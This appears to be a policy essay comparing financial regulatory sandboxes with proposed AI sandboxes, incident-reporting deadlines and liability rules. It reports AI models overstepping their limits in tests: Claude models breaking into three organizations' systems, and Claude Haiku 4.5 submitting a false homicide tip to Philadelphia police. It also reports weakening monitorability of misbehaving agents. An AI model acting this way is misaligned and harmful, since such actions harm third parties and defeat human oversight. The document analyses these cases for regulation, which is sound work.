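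A sandbox with real customers should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than a laboratory test would, which is a good argument for sandboxes. But more realistic trials can also hurt more people. After the hacking exercise, AISI paused its riskiest tests of this kind. It resumed most of them after tightening controls on internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These changes make the tests safer, but any limits on what a model can reach also make them less like ordinary use.

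Some banks similarly tidy up before an inspection, and supervisors can get around this by reading records from before the visit. The equivalent for AI is to read logs of ordinary use after a trial ends. Woodall points out that the House bill does not require such continuing testing or auditing, although models can change after approval. A clean trial of a general-purpose model is therefore weaker evidence than a clean trial of a payment app. The difference is smaller for a narrow product such as Utah's acne prescriber.

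### Harm that nobody notices

Victims of financial fraud usually find out eventually, because they ask for their money and don't get it, though this can take years (a median of four in the SEC's cases). People harmed by an AI system may never find out. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organizations during tests in which the models were mistakenly connected to the internet, and that two of the organizations did not notice.

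Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes less serious cases, some of which involved US government websites. In the best-known one, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On July 18 the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip from an invented witness. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms.

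The notification went to spam, so the police did not know that the tip had arrived or that it was false. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on September 28 while reviewing old test logs. The company told the police on October 7 (CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026)), 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic says it notified them as soon as its technical review was complete, and it calls the impact of these cases minimal.

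The SANDBOX Act would require a company to report a harmful incident within 72 hours after it occurs. Anthropic's notice would have been 78 days late under that rule. Even counting from the day the company found the tip, the notice took nine days, three times the limit. The comparison is loose, since the tip came from an internal test with no waiver, and a false tip that nobody read might not count as harm under the bill. But it shows that a short deadline does little if the company has not noticed the incident.

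Developers can miss much worse incidents. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found the three break-ins. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts that search had left out. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

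These searches are also the best evidence that AI harms can be easier to study than financial ones. Victims of financial harm usually know about the loss, but the firm hides the cause. In these cases the victim often knew nothing, but the developer had a record of every step, and no securities regulator has had records on the scale of these 481 million transcripts.

The weakness is that the developer controls the records and may use its own model to search them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues more broadly that detection has not kept pace with what AI can do.

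A duty to report incidents needs a duty to search for them. An honest company can unknowingly miss a deadline that runs from the incident, while a deadline that runs from discovery lets a company avoid reporting by not looking. A company that had to search its logs every week and report within 72 hours of a discovery would have to report anything its searches found within ten days of the incident.

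Developers that search less will still look better in counts of reported incidents. On that measure, Anthropic looks worse than a company that has never read its old transcripts, much as registered firms can appear more fraudulent than exempt ones.

### Where the right to sue disappears

Almost every financial exemption studied left antifraud liability in force, so the studies contain little evidence on what happens when a law removes that liability. The closest case is the protection for pandemic lenders, which probably did the most harm where lenders had no other reason to check borrowers.

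By that measure, the RISE Act is less worrying than SB 3444. It would protect developers when professionals use their products. But a doctor who remained liable would have a reason to check the model's work, though perhaps not the time or expertise. Under SB 3444, if a careless developer caused a catastrophe, there might be nobody else with a reason to check the model or the money to pay for the damage.

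Keeping antifraud liability would also protect people less in AI than in finance, because an AI developer can do great damage without deceiving anyone. Nobody at Anthropic lied to the Philadelphia police, for example. The closer equivalent in AI is liability for negligence, which the SANDBOX Act and the EU's sandboxes mostly leave in place.

Critics of the EU's design say this liability could deter developers from joining, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* Jon Truby of Qatar University and several coauthors would let developers test without it and settle liability after a successful trial. *Creating a Safe Testing Space for High-Risk AI*, also in The Regulatory Review, explains their argument that strict liability, which makes even a careful developer pay for any harm, amounts to a ban on models that are hard to test.

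That objection is reasonable against strict liability but weak against liability for negligence, which already excuses a developer that took proper care. The FCA's sandbox left firms' liabilities to consumers unchanged and still admitted more than 100 firms, although few of them could have caused damage on the scale that worries AI developers. There is too little evidence from the EU to answer the question yet. In May 2026, when negotiators agreed to move the deadline for national AI sandboxes to August 2027, only one of the 27 member states had one running.

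### The case for relief

Some differences make relief more attractive for AI than for finance. The SEC had almost 50 years of experience with registration under the Securities Act of 1933 before it adopted Regulation D, so it had a good idea of what it was giving up. Lawmakers wrote the first rules for advanced AI with hardly any experience of what would work. For example, thresholds based on the number of operations used in training are at best a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. The public loses less when a regulator suspends a poorly targeted rule.

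AI developers also have to guess what a court will consider reasonable care, much as companies had to guess what counted as a "public offering" before Rule 506. They would probably welcome a list of conditions like Rule 506's, even if it removed no duties. But firms and regulators might then treat the list as all that matters, as SEC staff did with Bear Stearns' capital ratio.

The best argument for relief is that it can give regulators information they lack. No AI regulator has the figures on harm that Kaplow's model requires. EU authorities must report each year on the incidents and lessons from their sandboxes, and supporters expect this to improve the rules. A regulator could learn even more by granting waivers at random. If 40 clinics qualified for a waiver and the regulator chose 20 by lottery, the other 20 would be a fair comparison group, which would largely remove selection bias.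 This would work for clinics, lenders and others that use AI, but there are too few leading developers for a lottery.

Whether the information is worth having depends on the terms, and the House bill would keep participants anonymous in the public reports.

Allen, who compares the two fields most directly, thinks that ten years of financial sandboxes offer limited support for AI ones. In 2025 she doubted that building ever larger models would overcome the limits of generative AI, a reason that looks weaker now because models have improved quickly since. Her other reasons hold up better. AI affects privacy, copyright and the environment as well as consumers, so a sandbox may need several regulators to agree, which proved hard when financial regulators tried to run tests across borders. Supporters of AI sandboxes also rely heavily on the finding that British sandbox firms raised more money,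 which may matter to an AI startup, but the leading developers already have plenty of investors.

Truby and coauthors share part of this doubt, conceding that their case rests on financial technology and may need more research before anyone applies it widely to AI. They also cite the satisfaction of firms in a sandbox run by Britain's data protection regulator, but firms would be satisfied with a program that helped them even if it helped no one else.

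### Which results survive

Results that depend on how firms and regulators respond to incentives are the most likely to hold for AI. Firms will probably stay just below a threshold when crossing it is expensive. Staying below should be at least as easy for AI developers, because a developer can control the size of a training run more precisely than a company can control its share price. This behavior is likely to be most common among mid-sized developers, because compliance costs little compared with training the largest models. Researchers may not be able to confirm it, since a few dozen models are too few to show a clear gap above the threshold.

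People who abuse exemptions will probably turn to the loosest condition that remains, as promoters did when they moved to state exemptions after the SEC tightened Rule 504. In the House bill, that could be the undefined requirement that a project make "substantial use" of AI. Relief meant to be temporary will probably last, because Canada's crypto platforms and American mortgage lenders kept theirs for reasons that had little to do with finance. AI supervisors will also probably see problems and fail to act as often as supervisors at the SEC and the Federal Reserve did.

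The share of Regulation D companies that closed and the ratio of fraud cases to offerings do not predict how often an AI developer will cause harm. The lack of a visible surge in fraud after Rule 506(c) allowed advertising does not predict this either, because a surge in AI harm could go unnoticed for much longer.

Two of the more encouraging results also apply less well to AI developers. Hedge funds reported more honestly once they had to publish basic facts about themselves, probably in part because investors could read those facts and withdraw their money. A business that buys access to a model can similarly stop buying, but bystanders the model might harm have no payments to withhold. Faster reporting ended the backdating of executives' gifts to charity, but an executive always knows when he has made a gift, while a developer may not know that its model has caused harm.
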